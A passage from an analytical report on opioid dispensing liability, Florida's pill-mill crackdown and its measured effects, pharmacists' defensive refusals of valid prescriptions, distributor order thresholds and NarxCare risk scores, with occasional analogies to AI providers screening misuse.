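A general objection to using public nuisance in this way is also that the doctrine traditionally protected rights people exercise in common, such as traveling on a public road. Someone who becomes addicted to a drug suffers a personal injury, and several courts have held that product liability law should deal with injuries from products. If selling a lawful product could be a nuisance whenever enough buyers misused it, many industries would face such suits. Breyer replied, in effect, that opioids are not an ordinary lawful product.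 Federal law lets a pharmacy dispense them in exchange for a promise to prevent diversion, and Walgreens had broken that promise. This reply depends on a regulatory duty, so it would be harder to use against an AI provider that no comparable law requires to check its customers.

### The federal suits and pooled knowledge

The Justice Department made public a complaint against CVS in December 2024 and sued Walgreens the following month, relying on federal statutes rather than public nuisance law. It accused both of knowingly filling invalid prescriptions, in violation of the Controlled Substances Act, and of billing government health programs for them, in violation of the False Claims Act. The allegations resembled Breyer's findings. For example, the department alleged that CVS had stopped pharmacists from warning one another about certain prescribers.

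Walgreens settled in April 2025 for up to $350 million, and CVS settled in October 2026 for $315 million, as Gunn reported. The settlements left open whose knowledge counts when the defendant is a company, a question that a trial might have answered.

Suppose one pharmacist knows that a doctor's patients arrive in groups, another knows that they pay cash, and an analyst at head office knows that the doctor prescribes more oxycodone than almost anyone in the state. Each might reasonably believe the prescriptions are valid, but a person who knew all three facts would not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several smaller checks at once. In 2010, another appeals court refused to allow this under the False Claims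 Act in a case against the contractor Science Applications International, because a company could then be liable for fraud when nobody in it knew a claim was false.

Breyer avoided the problem because the nuisance claim required only knowledge of the general hazard, which Walgreens' executives had themselves. He did combine evidence from people across the company, including auditors who knew that checklists were missing and pharmacists who knew which doctors to distrust. This was enough for a public nuisance claim in a trial court. After *Neumann's*, the government would find it harder to use the same method to prove that a chain "knowingly" filled a particular invalid prescription, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

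The difficulty is smaller when one employee knows enough to be suspicious and the company withholds the rest from them. At home, Gayle looked up doctors whose prescriptions worried her and found complaints and disciplinary proceedings that Walgreens had not told her about. An API provider might divide its information similarly. A filter might flag single requests, billing staff might see a sudden rise in volume, and a reviewer might read one troubling conversation without knowing about either.

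## Florida's crackdown: what enforcement achieved

Judge Breyer held Walgreens liable without estimating how many overdoses better checks would have prevented. Florida provides some evidence on that question. From 2010 to 2013 the state and the DEA acted against pill mills, pharmacies and distributors, and researchers later measured what happened to opioid supply and deaths. But these actions overlapped so much that it is hard to tell how much pharmacy enforcement contributed.

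### Three years of overlapping measures

Many Florida doctors sold the tablets themselves, so their customers did not need a pharmacy, and the state began its crackdown with the clinics. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) gives the dates of the state's measures, and Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* lists the DEA's actions against distributors.

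| Date | Measure | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Pain clinics must register with the state | Clinics |
| February 2010 | The DEA and Florida police begin a joint investigation, Operation Pill Nation | Clinics and their doctors |
| June 2010 | The DEA acts against four distributors that supplied Florida pain clinics | Distributors |
| Second half of 2010 | Purdue Pharma replaces OxyContin, its oxycodone brand, with a version that is harder to abuse | Users nationwide |
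| October 2010 | The state expands its clinic rules | Clinics |
| February 2011 | Police and the DEA raid clinics across the state | Clinics and their doctors |
| July 2011 | The state bans doctors from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices | Doctors |
| September 2011 | Pharmacies and other dispensers must report to a new state prescription database | Patients who visit several doctors |
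| 2012 | The DEA suspends the two CVS stores in Sanford, a Cardinal Health distribution center in Lakeland and a Walgreens distribution center in Jupiter | Pharmacies and distributors |
| July 2012 | The state expands its rules for wholesalers | Distributors |

Cardinal paid a $34 million fine and did not regain its Lakeland registration until 2014. Walgreens paid $80 million and gave up its Jupiter registration in 2013.

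### Half as many oxycodone deaths

Florida requires its medical examiners to report every death in which they detect a drug and to judge whether the drug helped cause it. From these reports, Johnson and colleagues counted 1,516 deaths caused by oxycodone, often in combination with other drugs, in 2010 and 735 in 2012. Deaths from all drugs fell from 3,201 to 2,666. By 2013, about 250 pain clinics had closed, and none of the state's 98 top oxycodone dispensers from 2010 still dispensed it on that scale.

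Oxycodone prescriptions at retail pharmacies fell by only 24%, much less than oxycodone deaths. That figure leaves out tablets that doctors sold from their own offices, so the total supply probably fell further. The crackdown may also have mostly removed drugs that people were misusing, which would help explain why deaths fell faster than prescriptions.

Johnson and colleagues had no comparison state, so they could not rule out that deaths would have fallen anyway. Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues (2016), in *Opioid overdose deaths and Florida's crackdown on pill mills*, compared Florida with North Carolina, which had a similar trend in death rates before 2010 and did not introduce new restrictions on pill mills. They analyzed 11,721 opioid deaths in Florida and 3,787 in North Carolina (Medical Xpress, 2015). They used Florida's earlier trend and the later changes in North Carolina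 to predict how many Floridians would have died without the crackdown. They estimated that it prevented 1,029 deaths from prescription opioid overdoses over 34 months. The gap between the predicted and actual death rates grew each year, from 0.6 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.0 in 2012.

Guy and Zhang (2020), in *Effect of State Policy Changes in Florida on Opioid-Related Overdoses*, also compared Florida with North Carolina, but they counted hospital stays and emergency visits. They estimated that Florida had 13,532 fewer stays and visits for prescription opioid overdoses between October 2011 and September 2015, with a margin of error of about 5,300. Both comparisons assume that North Carolina is a good guide to what would have happened in Florida without the crackdown. That is plausible, but one state is a weak basis for that prediction, particularly since no other state had as many pill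 mills as Florida.

The effect on ordinary retail dispensing was much smaller. Researchers followed 2.6 million patients in Florida and Georgia from July 2010 to September 2012. They estimated that after a year, Florida's clinic laws and database had reduced the volume of opioids dispensed by about 2.5%. The reduction came entirely from the prescribers and patients with the highest starting volumes. The researchers may have missed much of the effect of closures because they followed a fixed group, which a clinic or pharmacy could drop out of by shutting down.

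Other states' laws also seem to have had little effect on ordinary prescribing. Patient Care Online (2022) reports that McGinty and colleagues studied 13 states with new prescribing laws, some aimed at pill mills, and found no change in opioid prescribing for adults with commercial insurance.

### Separating the pharmacy cases from the rest

None of the Florida studies isolates the effect of pharmacy enforcement. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues credited the laws and police operations together, and Johnson and colleagues said they could not determine how much each policy contributed. Oxycodone deaths declined steadily from early 2011 instead of dropping suddenly after any one measure.

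Oxycodone deaths fell by 269 in 2011, before the DEA suspended the CVS stores or the two distribution centers, so these well-known cases cannot explain why the decline began. They may have contributed to the further fall of 512 deaths in 2012. The clinic raids and the dispensing ban fit the timing better, though the dates allow only a rough check.

Guy and Zhang thought the clinic laws probably had more effect than the database, because Florida did not require doctors to consult it, and earlier research had found that databases without such a requirement achieve little. A 2025 study by Stein and colleagues, which considered many state policies together, reached a different conclusion about databases. According to a summary by RAND, a research organization, both working databases and clinic laws were among the policies more likely to be associated with lower dispensing at pharmacies, while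 mandatory database checks no longer appeared to have an effect.

*Regulating Quasi-Legal Markets* (Mizushima, Powell and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence that clinic laws reduced both problematic prescribing and "doctor shopping," in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors. The study used claims data from Medicare, the federal health program mainly for people over 65. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the laws also cut opioid shipments to practitioners by 74%. The laws work partly by removing the profit a doctor makes from selling the drugs he prescribes. A pharmacist's duty to resolve red flags leaves that profit in place and only makes it harder for the doctor's customers to fill their prescriptions.

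### What happens when one supplier closes

To isolate the DEA's contribution, Donahoe collected 540 publicly reported federal actions from 2006 to 2014 that shut down opioid suppliers, at least temporarily. The actions covered 401 prescribers, 125 pharmacies or pharmacists, and 14 distribution facilities. Donahoe then matched them with federal records of opioid shipments.

Closing a supplier may achieve nothing if its customers can go to another one. Donahoe's model assumes that each pharmacy judges how risky a prescription looks and fills everything below its own limit. If all pharmacies have the same limit, closing one sends its customers to others. If one pharmacy is much more lenient than the rest, the riskiest prescriptions collect there, and closing it leaves those customers with no nearby alternative. API providers could face a similar pattern. If they all tolerated about the same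 risk, a misuser whose account one provider closed could open another elsewhere, but if most were strict, misusers would gather at the most lenient one.

Donahoe found that pharmacies did differ. When the DEA closed a pharmacy, the county's opioid supply fell by 146% of what that pharmacy had been dispensing, which suggests that other pharmacies became more cautious. The margin of error runs from 93% to 198%, so they may not have become more cautious, but they probably replaced few of the missing pills.

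Closing a distributor reduced supply by only 38% of what it had shipped, because ordinary pharmacies found new suppliers. The 10% of pharmacies with the highest predicted risk mostly did not find new ones, and they lost 95% of the supply. This partly answers the worry that a pharmacy refused by one wholesaler can order from another, since apparently few wholesalers would supply the riskiest pharmacies.

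Pharmacy closures removed 102 million doses over the nine years, compared with 600 million for prescribers and 271 million for distributors. That is about 0.8 million doses per pharmacy, 1.5 million per prescriber and 19 million per distribution facility. Together, the closures cut the national supply by only 4%, and nearly half of American counties saw no effect.

Closing a doctor's practice can also sharply reduce a pharmacy's business without any action against the pharmacy. Tug Valley Pharmacy in Mingo County, West Virginia, was among the ten largest dispensers of oxycodone and hydrocodone in the country. Its shipments fell sharply after the DEA raided a clinic whose prescriptions it had been filling.

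Donahoe estimates that the 540 actions prevented 5,948 drug deaths, about 30% of them in Florida. When enforcement removed 1% of a county's opioids, deaths there from all drug poisonings fell by about 0.22%. The estimate compares counties in the same state at the same time, so a law that affected all of Florida equally could not produce the result. But the dispensing ban hit hardest in counties with many clinics, where the DEA was also most active, so the estimate may include some of the ban's effect. The estimate also combines every kind of supplier, so it does not show how many deaths the pharmacy closures alone prevented.

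*Disrupting drug markets* (Soliman, 2025) found that federal action against a single doctor reduced a county's opioid dispensing by 10%. The decline grew over time, and supply did not rise in neighboring areas. By contrast, Soliman said in an interview with the American Economic Association, *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), that dispensing fell near a closed pharmacy but rose a little further away, which canceled out the reduction. A former DEA official suggested that this was because corrupt doctors tend to work alone while corrupt pharmacists belong to larger criminal networks, but Soliman could not test this.

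This conflicts with Donahoe's result for pharmacies. Donahoe repeated the analysis for larger areas, made up of counties linked by commuting, and still found no sign of replacement. But pill-mill customers traveled much further than commuters, and Soliman looked up to 100 miles away. The two studies also counted different cases, with about 45 actions against pharmacies in Soliman's and 125 in Donahoe's. There is therefore good evidence that closing pharmacies reduces the supply nearby, but not that it reduces the total supply.

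Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025), in *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion*, used pharmacy closures to estimate the extent of diversion. For example, Bob's Pharmacy in Winter Haven, Florida, was buying about 287,000 hydrocodone tablets a month, compared with a national average of around 6,000. After the DEA shut it down in 2008, sales at nearby pharmacies rose only slightly. Gui and colleagues reasoned that patients in pain could easily have switched pharmacies, so most of the missing sales must have been for nonmedical use. Across about 800 suspected closures, opioid shipments within five miles fell by 5%, while shipments to the remaining pharmacies rose by a statistically insignificant 1%.

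Their model based on this reasoning classifies 581 Florida pharmacies, 14% of the total, as "rogue," meaning more than 90% likely to sell for nonmedical use. It attributes just over half of all pharmacy opioids in ten states from 2008 to 2010 to such use. Both figures depend on patients with valid prescriptions being able to switch pharmacies freely. If wary pharmacists turned some of these patients away, the model would count the purchases they could not make as diversion. The list of closures is also uncertain, because Gui and colleagues inferred closures from shipments that stopped after rapid growth, and they counted far more than other researchers have found.

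### Chains and independents

The Walgreens and Albertsons cases suggest that a company can write sensible rules and fail to apply them. Independent pharmacies usually have no head office to write such rules. Janssen and Zhang (2023), in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, found that independents dispensed 39.1% more opioids and 60.5% more OxyContin than chain pharmacies.

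Independent pharmacies may dispense more opioids than chains because their customers differ. An independent beside a cancer clinic would properly sell more opioids than a chain store in a shopping mall. Janssen and Zhang tested this explanation in two ways. First, they found that opioid dispensing fell after independents became chain pharmacies. Second, they examined OxyContin sales after the release of a new version that was less attractive to people who misused the drug but no less useful for pain. A larger fall in sales at independents than at chains would suggest that some of the independents' earlier sales were for misuse. On this basis, they attributed at least a third of the gap in OxyContin dispensing to nonmedical demand.

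This is the best evidence that company controls reduce diversion, though it doesn't identify which controls matter. A change of owner can bring new software, new stock limits and a new pharmacist at once, and a large chain also has more to lose from a DEA case. Up to two thirds of the OxyContin gap may be unrelated to diversion. Gui and colleagues also found that medical users preferred chains and nonmedical users preferred independents, which fits Donahoe's idea that risky customers gather where the limits are loosest. Chains could then appear to have less diversion than independents even if they don't check prescriptions very well.

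### From tablets to heroin and fentanyl

Someone addicted to oxycodone may turn to heroin when the tablets run out. The new version of OxyContin provides the clearest test of this, because the drug changed everywhere at once while misuse had varied greatly between states. According to *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Donahoe reports that studies by Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) and by Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that extra heroin deaths offset the fall in prescription opioid deaths.

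Studies of enforcement and clinic laws mostly found less substitution.

| Source | What changed | Prescription opioids | Heroin or black market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | All of Florida's measures, 2010 to 2012 | 668 fewer deaths | 60 more heroin deaths |
| Guy and Zhang | Florida's clinic laws and database | Fewer hospital visits | No detectable effect on heroin visits |
| Soliman | Federal action against doctors | Two fewer deaths for each extra heroin death | Heroin deaths up 50% |
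| Donahoe | Closure of 540 suppliers | Deaths down 0.27% for each 1% of supply removed | No increase in heroin deaths |
| Gui and colleagues | Simulated removal of each county's ten most suspect pharmacies | Over 25% less diversion | Black market offsets more than a third of the drop in nonmedical use through pharmacies |

Johnson and colleagues probably undercounted heroin deaths, because the body turns heroin into morphine and examiners may find only the morphine. Deaths attributed to morphine rose by 152 over the same two years. If all 152 were heroin deaths, the rise in heroin deaths would equal about a quarter of the fall in deaths from other opioids, instead of about a tenth. A quarter is an upper estimate, because morphine prescriptions also rose by 38%. Some users evidently also switched to other prescription drugs. Deaths from hydromorphone, another strong opioid, nearly tripled,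 from 60 to 176.

Soliman and Donahoe disagree less than they seem to. Soliman's figures imply that heroin deaths canceled half of the reduction in prescription opioid deaths, and Donahoe's main estimate rules out only an offset above 54%. Donahoe's second test, based on the 100 largest supply cuts, rules out an offset above 8% over two years. But most of those cuts came in late 2007, before heroin had spread to many places where people misused pills. Users who lost their supply in 2011 could find heroin more easily, so the 2007 result is a weak guide to Florida's crackdown.

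The closest AI equivalent of street heroin is a model that anyone can download and run, because no provider sees the requests people make to it. Someone who can use such a model may lose little when a provider refuses their request.

Most of these studies end before fentanyl became the main cause of opioid deaths. Donahoe's data stop in 2014 and Guy and Zhang's in 2015. *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation*, a study from South Florida, reports that opioid deaths in Florida rose sharply from 2014 to 2016 as fentanyl entered the drug supply. *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder*, a recent review, puts the state's overdose deaths in 2022 at 7,827, nearly three times the 2012 figure. Studies that end before 2016 cannot count among the crackdown's harms the death of someone who moved from oxycodone to heroin in 2012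 and died of fentanyl in 2016.

There is some evidence of such delayed harm. Gui and colleagues' estimates of local black markets in 2008 to 2010 predicted later opioid deaths. Doonan, Wheeler-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *How do restrictions on opioid prescribing, harm reduction, and treatment coverage policies*, found that states with more prescribing restrictions had more overdose harm from 2013 to 2016, which the researchers think may reflect early unintended consequences. But those restrictions were much broader than action against pill mills. Fentanyl also spread through states that had never had a crackdown, and Florida ranked only 18th for overdose deaths in 2022.

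The delayed benefits are just as hard to count. Soliman argues that cutting the supply of pills also stops new people from becoming addicted, and the people spared would never appear in the death records. Their number matters more over longer periods, because the users who switched to heroin were a fixed group, whereas the pill mills would have kept addicting new people.

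## Patients turned away: the cost of defensive refusal

The studies of Florida's crackdown counted deaths, hospital visits and tablets, but not patients who could not fill valid prescriptions. A pharmacist who can't easily tell a valid prescription from an invalid one may refuse both, and the law gave pharmacists good reasons to do so.

### Why refusal is the safer mistake

A pharmacist can err by filling an invalid prescription or by refusing a valid one. *Does Your Controlled Substance Compliance Program Adequately Address Pharmacists' Corresponding Responsibility?*, a 2017 Pharmacy Times article by lawyers, gives examples of the consequences of the first error. In January 2017 Costco agreed to pay $11.75 million to settle allegations that its pharmacies had filled improper prescriptions. It also budgeted about $127 million over five years for a new pharmacy management system. In 2013 California's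 pharmacy board revoked one pharmacist's license and the pharmacy's permit, and ordered them to pay nearly $40,000 in costs.

Federal drug law has no matching penalty for refusing a valid prescription. Some states require pharmacists to dispense legally prescribed drugs unless they know, or should know, that a prescription is improper. But a patient who relies on such a rule has to complain and then show that the pharmacist's doubts were unreasonable.

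| Who can act | After a wrong fill | After a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DEA | Fines, loss of registration or prosecution | Nothing |
| State board | Loss of license | Possible discipline, if state law restricts refusals |
| Patients and governments, in court | Negligence and public nuisance suits | Disability discrimination suits, with little success so far |
| Employer | Discipline for breaking company policy | Customer complaints that may count against the pharmacist |

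Suppose *p* is the chance that a prescription is invalid, *F* is the pharmacist's loss from wrongly filling it, and *R* is the loss from wrongly refusing it. A pharmacist who wants to minimize expected loss will fill the prescription only if *p* is less than *R* / (*R* + *F*). If the two losses are equal, the pharmacist fills any prescription that is more likely valid than not. If *F* is 99 times *R*, the pharmacist refuses whenever the chance of invalidity is above 1%. A pharmacist who refuses prescriptions with a 1% chance of being invalid turns away, on average, 99 valid ones for each invalid one.

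Real pharmacists care about their patients, and regulators never discover most wrong fills. Employers may also push pharmacists to fill prescriptions, as Walgreens did when it counted customer complaints against its staff. A phone call can change the estimate of *p*, but a busy pharmacist may not have time to make one.

### Florida's duty to ask before refusing

Florida's earlier rule, the Board of Pharmacy's *Standards of Practice for the Dispensing of Controlled Substances*, required pharmacists to question a prescription when they saw certain signs, such as a patient who received only controlled drugs. The board began to reconsider its approach after the crackdown. Conschafter, a blog editor at the advocacy group Alliance for Patient Access, describes a committee of doctors, pharmacists and drug suppliers that heard from frustrated patients who had struggled to fill legitimate prescriptions.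 Their testimony doesn't show how many patients had this problem, but it persuaded the board to rewrite the rule.

The new version took effect on December 24, 2015. The Florida Board of Pharmacy's *Validate Pain Medication Prescriptions* (2015) explains what a pharmacist must do before refusing a prescription:

1. Contact the patient, or the patient's representative, about the concern.
2. Contact the prescriber or the prescriber's agent.

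The pharmacist may replace one of these conversations with a search of the state's prescription database. If the patient or the prescriber refuses to cooperate, the pharmacist doesn't have to continue the checks. A pharmacist who has reason to believe that a prescriber is involved in diversion must report the prescriber to the state health department. The board also required a two-hour course for every license renewal. The course had to cover access for patients with valid prescriptions as well as the detection of invalid ones.

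Under the *Holiday CVS* test, a pharmacist had to make inquiries before filling a suspicious prescription. Florida required inquiries before refusing one too, so a pharmacist could no longer avoid the work by saying no. A pharmacist could still make one call, remain doubtful and turn the patient away. Florida's pharmacy board also told pharmacists not to fear discipline from it "or other regulatory or enforcement agencies" for legitimate dispensing, but it could not promise this on behalf of the DEA.

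### Dose limits and disability suits

In 2016 the CDC published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's dose to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day or more, or to justify such a dose carefully. MME converts doses of different opioids to the equivalent dose of morphine. For acute pain, the CDC said patients would rarely need more than seven days' supply. The guideline was for clinicians, not pharmacists, and excluded cancer treatment and end-of-life care. But in 2019 the American Medical Association's trustees found that national pharmacy chains and insurers had based their own restrictive policies on the guideline.

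Edith Fuog, a Florida patient with chronic pain after breast cancer and a serious infection, sued CVS over such a policy. William Smith, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ruled on her complaint in May 2022. The law firm Sirianni Youtz Spoonemore Hamburger reproduced his opinion in *Notice of Additional Authority* (2022), a filing in another case. Fuog said she had tried about 30 CVS pharmacies without success, offering her medical records each time and begging pharmacists to call her doctor's personal cell phone. She said one pharmacy manager blamed the CDC guideline and the DEA's scrutiny, adding, "It is too much of a liability and a risk to fill it."

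CVS asked Judge Smith to dismiss the case before any evidence was considered, so he had to assume that Fuog's account was true and did not decide whether the policy existed. He found it plausible that CVS treated 90 MME and seven days as fixed limits. He also accepted, for the moment, her argument that this was proxy discrimination. An employer that rejects people with gray hair is discriminating by age, and Fuog argued that a company that rejects large opioid prescriptions is likewise discriminating by disability. She cited research linking disability with larger prescriptions. The judge let her claim against CVS's pharmacies continue and dismissed the one against CVS Caremark, which manages prescription benefits.

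If Fuog's account is accurate, Florida's new rule did little to help her. The refusals she described came after the 2016 guideline, when Florida pharmacists already had to try to resolve their concerns before refusing to fill a prescription.

Susan Smith, a California patient, made similar claims against Walgreens and Costco and lost. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc*, she alleged that the companies blacklisted some patients, limited doses and durations, demanded full medical records, and required patients to fill prescriptions for other drugs along with the opioid. Costco denied having a policy that restricted opioids. Walgreens admitted having a policy for refusing opioid prescriptions but said it applied to everyone equally. *Patient Alleges Chain's Opioid Policy Violates Antidiscrimination Statutes* (Fink, 2024)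 reports Smith's claim that the chain wanted to protect itself from more opioid lawsuits.

Smith's judge, Charles Breyer, also heard San Francisco's case against Walgreens. He dismissed her suit for good in September 2022, a month after he had held Walgreens liable to the city. The rulings don't conflict, since the city's case concerned missing checks and Smith's concerned disability discrimination. However, Walgreens ended up paying San Francisco $230 million over the missing checks and paid Smith nothing for its allegedly excessive refusals.

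The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.* (2024), a ruling that does not bind later courts. The court said that none of the studies Smith cited mentioned a dose or duration threshold, so she had not shown that exceeding one was a good proxy for disability. It also said that she had no figures on how many disabled patients could manage with less, and that the policy burdened anyone with a large prescription, disabled or not.

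That last reason is weak if nearly everyone above the limit is disabled, because equal treatment then means little in practice. But Smith had to provide evidence that nearly everyone above the limit was disabled, and she did not. Her facts were also weaker than Fuog's. Costco had refused her three times, and she had regularly filled her prescriptions at Walgreens despite some trouble.

### The patient refused at both ends

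Distance rules have caused similar trouble for patients who see specialists. In its 2026 letter to pharmacists, the Louisiana pain clinic Accurate Clinic describes a patient who lives in Baton Rouge. A CVS there refused her prescription because the clinic was more than 50 miles away. A CVS in Kenner, near the clinic, then refused it because her home was more than 50 miles away.

The clinic argues that distance made sense as a red flag before states had prescription databases, when people traveled to hide that they were using several pharmacies. A pharmacist can now look up those other prescriptions. This is a good argument against refusing on distance alone, although a database won't reveal a corrupt doctor whose patients all use one distant pharmacy. The clinic also asks pharmacists who plan to stop serving a patient to supply one last week of medication, which would give the patient time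 to find another pharmacy before withdrawal begins.

### Buprenorphine, a treatment that looks like a risk

Buprenorphine is an opioid used to treat opioid addiction. It relieves craving and withdrawal with much less danger of stopping a person's breathing. *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* (Varisco, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports that treatment with drugs of this kind cuts the risk of death by more than half. Buprenorphine is involved in only about 2% of opioid overdose deaths, nearly all of which also involve another substance. Even so, about half of community pharmacies don't stock it, and one in five refuse to order it.

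The usual red flags fit these patients badly, because many live far from a doctor who will treat them and some see one by video. For *Rural community pharmacist willingness to dispense Suboxone®*, a study in Appalachia, researchers asked local pharmacists why they turned down buprenorphine prescriptions. Common answers included that the patient was new to the pharmacy, came from another state, or also wanted syringes. Three callers then telephoned the same 15 pharmacies, posing as such patients with scripts based on these answers. None of the pharmacists' reasons shows that a prescription is invalid. Someone who wants clean syringes may well still be injecting drugs, and so may need the treatment urgently.

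Buprenorphine availability varies by state and survey. *Availability of medications for opioid use disorder in outpatient and inpatient pharmacies*, a survey of 200 pharmacies in South Florida, used an earlier estimate that 42% of pharmacies in Texas had the drug available. A pharmacy without it may have little demand for it, so stocking figures overstate deliberate refusal. The share of pharmacies that won't order it, one in five, is a better measure of refusal.

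Some pharmacies refuse all controlled drugs to whole groups of patients. In September 2025, for *Prescription denied*, Khan and Howard (2026) checked every pharmacy that California's directory listed within ten miles of Fresno. A caller asked whether each one accepted new patients with Medi-Cal, the state's insurance program for people on low incomes. They recorded 46 of the 95 listings as refusing controlled drugs to these patients. One pharmacy explained, "we don't even have enough for OUR patients."

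The count of 46 is probably too high. The caller could not get through to any of the 22 CVS stores on the patient line, but the study classed only nine listings as unreachable. When the researchers used a line reserved for medical providers, 19 of the CVS stores said they accepted Medi-Cal patients. At least ten of the 46 were therefore probably CVS stores the caller could not reach. The remaining refusals are still a large share of the city's pharmacies. Low Medi-Cal payments, fear of the DEA and stock shortages may each explain some of them.

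### Order limits that pharmacists can't see

In 2021 the country's largest drug distributors agreed to settle most states' opioid lawsuits. The settlement, which took effect in 2022, requires each distributor to set a threshold for each pharmacy's orders of controlled drugs and to report any order that crosses it to the DEA. Distributors usually calculate these thresholds from a pharmacy's past dispensing, much as Masters did. They are not allowed to discuss the thresholds with the pharmacies.

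The limits are secret because a pill mill that knew its limit could order just below it, but this also keeps honest pharmacies from planning around theirs. If an API provider kept its filter settings secret, its honest customers would have the same problem.

Varisco and colleagues interviewed 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia, mostly in focus groups. The pharmacists had put a good deal of effort into guessing their limits on controlled drugs. One in California had run a report and concluded that these drugs could make up no more than 20% of the pharmacy's prescriptions. A West Virginia pharmacist said a distributor had stopped supplying all controlled drugs without warning. Another said a store next door to an addiction treatment center used up its allowance two weeks early and could not order more until the next period began.

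Thresholds based on past dispensing are especially poorly suited to buprenorphine. When a treatment clinic opens, nearby pharmacies suddenly need more of the drug, and the distributor's software flags the increase as suspicious.

Some pharmacists rationed their stock before they reached a limit. A Texas pharmacist tried to restrict out-of-town prescriptions to keep enough for regular customers with conditions such as cancer. A California pharmacist said DEA inspectors had shown a particular interest in buprenorphine, and concluded, "that's not what I want to be dispensing." These pharmacies turned patients away although nobody had found anything wrong with their prescriptions.

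The settlement requires distributors to set separate thresholds for each family of drugs, but the pharmacists repeatedly described cases in which crossing the threshold for one drug had cut off their supply of all opioids. Their accounts may be incomplete, since they could not see the thresholds, and nobody collects figures on how often pharmacies cross them. The interviews show how the thresholds affect pharmacists' decisions, but not how many patients went without treatment.

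Varisco and colleagues then asked 22 experts for remedies. The experts recommended that distributors monitor buprenorphine separately from other drugs and urgently approve requests for higher limits. They also advised pharmacists to stop turning patients away over limits the pharmacy might not have reached. The experts supported a proposal that distributors warn pharmacies before cutting them off, but reviewers later removed it because the settlement's secrecy terms made it unworkable.

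### What NarxCare calculates

Nearly every state runs a prescription drug monitoring program, a database of controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor or pharmacist who looks up a patient often sees scores above the records. The scores come from NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health. In 2023, 44 of the country's 54 monitoring programs reportedly used it.

NarxCare shows two kinds of score, both from 000 to 999. According to Bamboo Health, a patient gets one Narx Score each for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. The last digit is the number of prescriptions the patient currently has in that class. The first two digits depend on the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the strength of the drugs and any overlap between prescriptions, with recent prescriptions counting for more. A narcotics score of 652 therefore means the patient has two current narcotics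 prescriptions.

The Overdose Risk Score uses logistic regression, which multiplies each of ten facts about a patient's prescriptions by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) draws on Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) to describe how the company built the score. It compared more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses in one Midwestern state with 500,000 patients of similar age and the same sex who had not. The inputs include total opioid dose over one and two years, the number of prescriptions above 120 MME a day, and the number of different prescribers.

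Neither score uses a diagnosis. A patient who gets opioids from a cancer specialist, a surgeon and a family doctor has three prescribers, as does someone who visits three doctors to get tablets to sell.

### How accurate the scores are

Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75 for its overdose model, meaning that three out of four people the model flags are cases. Its other figures imply that the model finds about 57% of all cases. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this performance with the published inputs, using California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. Their best precision was 0.32, and some of their models reached only 0.01. Using more complex models and adding data on patients' neighborhoods did not close the gap.

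This was not an exact test of NarxCare. The California data doesn't record overdoses, so the researchers had their models predict who would receive medication for addiction. In the insurance data, the models predicted several kinds of opioid-related harm. A model can do worse just because it is predicting a different outcome. Wang and colleagues also list other possible causes, such as inputs the company has not disclosed or data leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the data used to predict it. Since the company keeps parts of the model secret, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

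The 0.75 would probably not hold at a pharmacy counter. About one person in a hundred in Bamboo Health's data had died of an overdose, a much larger share than among ordinary patients. The rarer an outcome is, the more false positives a model produces for each correct warning.

There is little other evidence. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found three public studies of the overdose score, all on patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid harms to some extent, about as well as simpler red flag methods. Nobody had published a comparison of its accuracy across patient groups, and nobody had tested whether using it reduced overdoses or improved doctors' treatment decisions.

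The Department of Veterans Affairs tested its own system, STORM, much more thoroughly. Its developers used the records of about 1.1 million veterans, nearly all who were prescribed opioids in 2010, and researchers later ran randomized evaluations of its effects on patients. STORM also suggests ways to reduce a patient's risk, whereas a score alone can easily lead to refusal. Testing showed that STORM was less accurate for older, female and non-white veterans. NarxCare may or may not have similar problems.

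Two small comparisons suggest that prescription records often disagree with patients' answers to direct questions. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a review, cites a study in which a narcotics score agreed only fairly well with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. *Identifying Prescription-Opioid-Related Risks Using Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs' Algorithms* compared an alert system with a screening tool for opioid addiction. The alerts flagged 46 people and the screening tool identified 37, but only 12 were on both lists. A screening tool is not a diagnosis, so some of the other 34 flagged people may have had a problem. Still, the alerts missed 25 of the 37 people whose answers suggested addiction.

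### Whom the scores flag

The law professor Jennifer Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) that these systems serve the police better than patients, because law enforcement agencies funded them and use their data to find suspicious prescribers. She expects inflated scores for women and racial minorities with complex pain; poor, uninsured and rural patients; and patients with other disabilities or illnesses, because she considers the inputs poor proxies for misuse. For example, a person without steady insurance may have to change doctors often.

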